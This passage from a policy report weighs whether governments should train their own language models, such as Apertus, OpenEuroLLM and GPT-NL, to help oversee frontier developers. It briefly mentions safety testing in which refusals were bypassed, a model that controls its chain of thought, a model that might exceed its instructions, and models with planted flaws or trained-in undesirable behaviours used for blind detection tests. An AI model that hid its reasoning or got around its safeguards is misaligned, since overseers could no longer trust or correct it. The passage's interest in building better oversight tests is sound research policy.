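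Schlag, of the Swiss team, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, can also process images and sound, and CSCS (2026) describes it as a step towards "sovereign AI". By September people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but it was still weak at important tasks, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Apertus 2.0 was in training that autumn and is due in 2027. It will be the largest model the team can train on its own machine.

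### OpenEuroLLM and GPT-NL

OpenEuroLLM is a group of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley and develop home-grown LLMs*. It aims to cover all the EU's official languages, comply with the AI Act and get European businesses to use its models, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. These aims do not include helping the AI Office examine other developers' models.

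In December 2025 the project received over 10 million GPU hours on four of the EU's supercomputers, including JUPITER. OpenEuroLLM (2025) calls the project the first in AI to get strategic access across several EuroHPC centres. The EU has already used this kind of access to build models, and its own testers could use it too.

By March 2026 the project had trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models, some of them on 4 trillion tokens, to find the best mix of languages. It planned an 8-billion-parameter model and then a larger one, for which it needed more computing, according to OpenEuroLLM (2026). The method used with the small models could be useful to overseers, because the team changed the training data in a controlled way and measured the effect. Testers could vary the dangerous material in the training data instead of the languages.

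EuroLLM-22B, a related European model with 22 billion parameters, is also meant to serve European languages. According to the University of Edinburgh, its developers won 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video.

The Dutch government set a more modest goal for GPT-NL. Three public organisations, including the Netherlands Forensic Institute, started the project in 2023 with €13.5 million and began training the model in June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). TNO, an applied research organisation, leads the project. A test version went to its first users in February 2026. It did better on summaries than GPT-3, a model from 2020.

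GPT-NL's first users tried it on government letters, a municipal chatbot and the classification of forensic evidence. TNO later tested it with journalists. None of these projects involved checking another company's AI model. The team learned how to license news articles by reaching a paid agreement with the association of Dutch news publishers. That experience could help officials who write or enforce copyright rules, but they would learn little from it about what a frontier model can do.

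Moerel also argues that a country that builds nothing has no negotiating position with foreign suppliers. But building a model that beats GPT-3 on summaries is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to give Dutch officials access to its newest model.

### Models from American laboratories

The Department of Energy makes the clearest official claim that a government's own models help it check models built by others. Its AI strategy of October 2025 lists models for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They work in secure settings, and the department calls them "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models". The description omits their size, their cost and how they are used in the assessments.

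Government-trained models could plausibly help with questions that companies are not allowed to see. For example, a model trained on secret nuclear data could mark thousands of a commercial model's answers inside a classified network, leaving weapons scientists to check only the doubtful ones. It would not have to be as capable as the model under test, because marking an answer against known facts is easier than producing it. This is a good reason to train a specialised model, but not a large general one.

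Genesis-Science-1, the department's open-weight model under the Genesis Mission, is meant for science, as are the open models that the NSF and Nvidia are funding. The government does not appear to have published any plan to use these models to oversee frontier developers, though outside researchers could use them that way once the weights are available.

### Cheaper ways to learn the same things

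A testing body that wants to study the internals of a capable model can download an open-weight one, since these trail closed models by only months in cyber capability. Apertus, a public model, was trained with about a third of the computing estimated for GPT-4, so a tester would learn more about current dangers from a good open-weight model than from a public model of that size.

Developers of open-weight models, however, keep the training data to themselves and often reveal little more about it than the number of tokens, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out. Fully open models fill this gap. The Apertus team has published its model's training code, intermediate checkpoints and the scripts that recreate the training data, so an official in London or Brussels can follow how the model's abilities developed without paying for a training run.

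The Swiss team similarly tested its method against OLMo 2, an American family of fully open models, by training its own models on the first part of OLMo 2's data in the original order. Its 7-billion-parameter model matched OLMo 2's error rate with 30 percent fewer tokens. Because the data were public, the team could separate the effect of its method from that of the data. One fully open model can support many such experiments, so not every country needs to pay for its own.

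Reading published records does not replace experience in training models, but a government can hire people who have that experience. It could also place its own staff with a frontier developer, as METR and Goodfire are due to do at OpenAI to study models during training. Officials would then learn how the abilities they worry about develop in the developer's own models. The developer would have to agree to the arrangement and could end it.

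Training also takes staff away from testing. GPT-NL took about 25 people, and the American testing centre probably has only about 30 technical staff. Much of the work involved in training is of little use to a tester. The Apertus engineers spent a lot of effort on faulty drivers, an operating system bug and slow file storage. A testing body that runs open-weight models on a public supercomputer will meet some of the same problems, but it can solve them without training a model.

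Another frontier model would also add to the danger. If the government published the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards, and if it kept them secret, it would have to protect another valuable target from hackers. Small public models add little to these risks. The Apertus team bypassed the model's refusals before asking about weapons, since any user could do the same, and found the answers no more useful than sources that are quick to find. A frontier model would be much less likely to produce that result.

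The government would also have to judge its own model. The Apertus team tested its model and decided that nothing it found justified a delay, which was probably right for a model of that ability. But a ministry that had spent billions on a frontier model and promised it to voters would be under much more pressure to reach the same conclusion, and the body testing the model might report to the minister in charge of building it.

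### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

No single European state could easily afford a frontier model, so several groups have proposed a joint laboratory named after CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years. Elsewhere, the think tank gives a range of €30 billion to €35 billion, about a third of the budget of the EU's seven-year research programme. The laboratory would have one site for its researchers and up to five for its computers, and its main mission would be to make AI trustworthy. The think tank argues that the EU cannot leave this task to foreign companies or achieve it by regulation alone.

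CLAIRE and euRobotics, two European research associations, asked for €100 billion over six years, according to Science|Business. That is about €17 billion a year, compared with nearly €12 billion in the think tank's plan. A Commission source expected a much smaller start, as a pilot within the existing research programme that could grow from 2028. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes another version, in which countries worldwide would research safer AI together.

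The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the name in February 2025, when she announced the gigafactories and said that Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success. The gigafactories are computing centres, largely for private users. Bálint Pataki, one of the think tank's researchers, considers them the right way to carry out the plan, but they would become a joint laboratory only if somebody also hired scientists and set a research programme. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* adds that the Swiss might be left out because they are not in the EU, although few public teams in Europe have more experience of training a large model.

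A successful laboratory would give European officials somewhere to learn how frontier models develop. But it would be a very expensive way to improve oversight, since the think tank's plan would cost more than 150 times as much a year as AISI. The spending makes sense only if Europe also wants the research, the companies or the independence, and those benefits need their own justification.

### Training at the frontier, on a small scale, or not at all

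The best reason for a government to train a frontier model would be evidence that overseers need to see certain behaviour develop from the start of training and cannot do so in smaller models. There are hints of this in GPT-6 Astra, which controls its chain of thought better than an older model did. Testers might want to know when in training that ability appeared, but asking OpenAI for the checkpoints, or requiring them by law, would be much cheaper than training a new model.

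A state's own frontier model would also not reveal what a foreign one can do. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, Britain lacked information about that model. An equally strong British model could have helped the country's hospitals and banks prepare for similar attacks, but AISI would still not have known whether Mythos 5.1 tended to exceed its instructions.

Training small models for research has much better evidence behind it. The planted passages in Apertus produced a finding that nobody could have got by testing a finished closed model. Controlled experiments can be cheap, too. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, as OpenEuroLLM did, takes

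6 × 2 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

At the speed of the Apertus run, that is about 43,000 GPU hours, or $107,000. Twenty such models, ten with a planted flaw and ten without, would cost about $2.1 million and take less than 2 percent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Testers who did not know which models had the flaw could then find out how well their methods work.

Governments often will not need to train a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues used the Isambard-AI supercomputer to train undesirable behaviours into existing open-weight models. This costs far less and works with much larger models. Training from scratch is worth the extra money when the question concerns the original data, such as whether removing texts on dangerous biology keeps that information out of a model. It may also matter for studying hidden flaws, because a flaw that forms early in training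 could be harder to detect than one that testers add at the end. Experiments on small models cannot establish how a frontier model behaves, so testers would have to repeat the most important ones on the largest open-weight models they can run.

A testing body with few engineers should not train any models of its own for now. The American centre would probably gain more from having people to read its agents' records, or from longer access to unreleased models, than from its own model. The AI Office is in a similar position, and it could start by offering jobs to a few of the people who trained Apertus or OpenEuroLLM.
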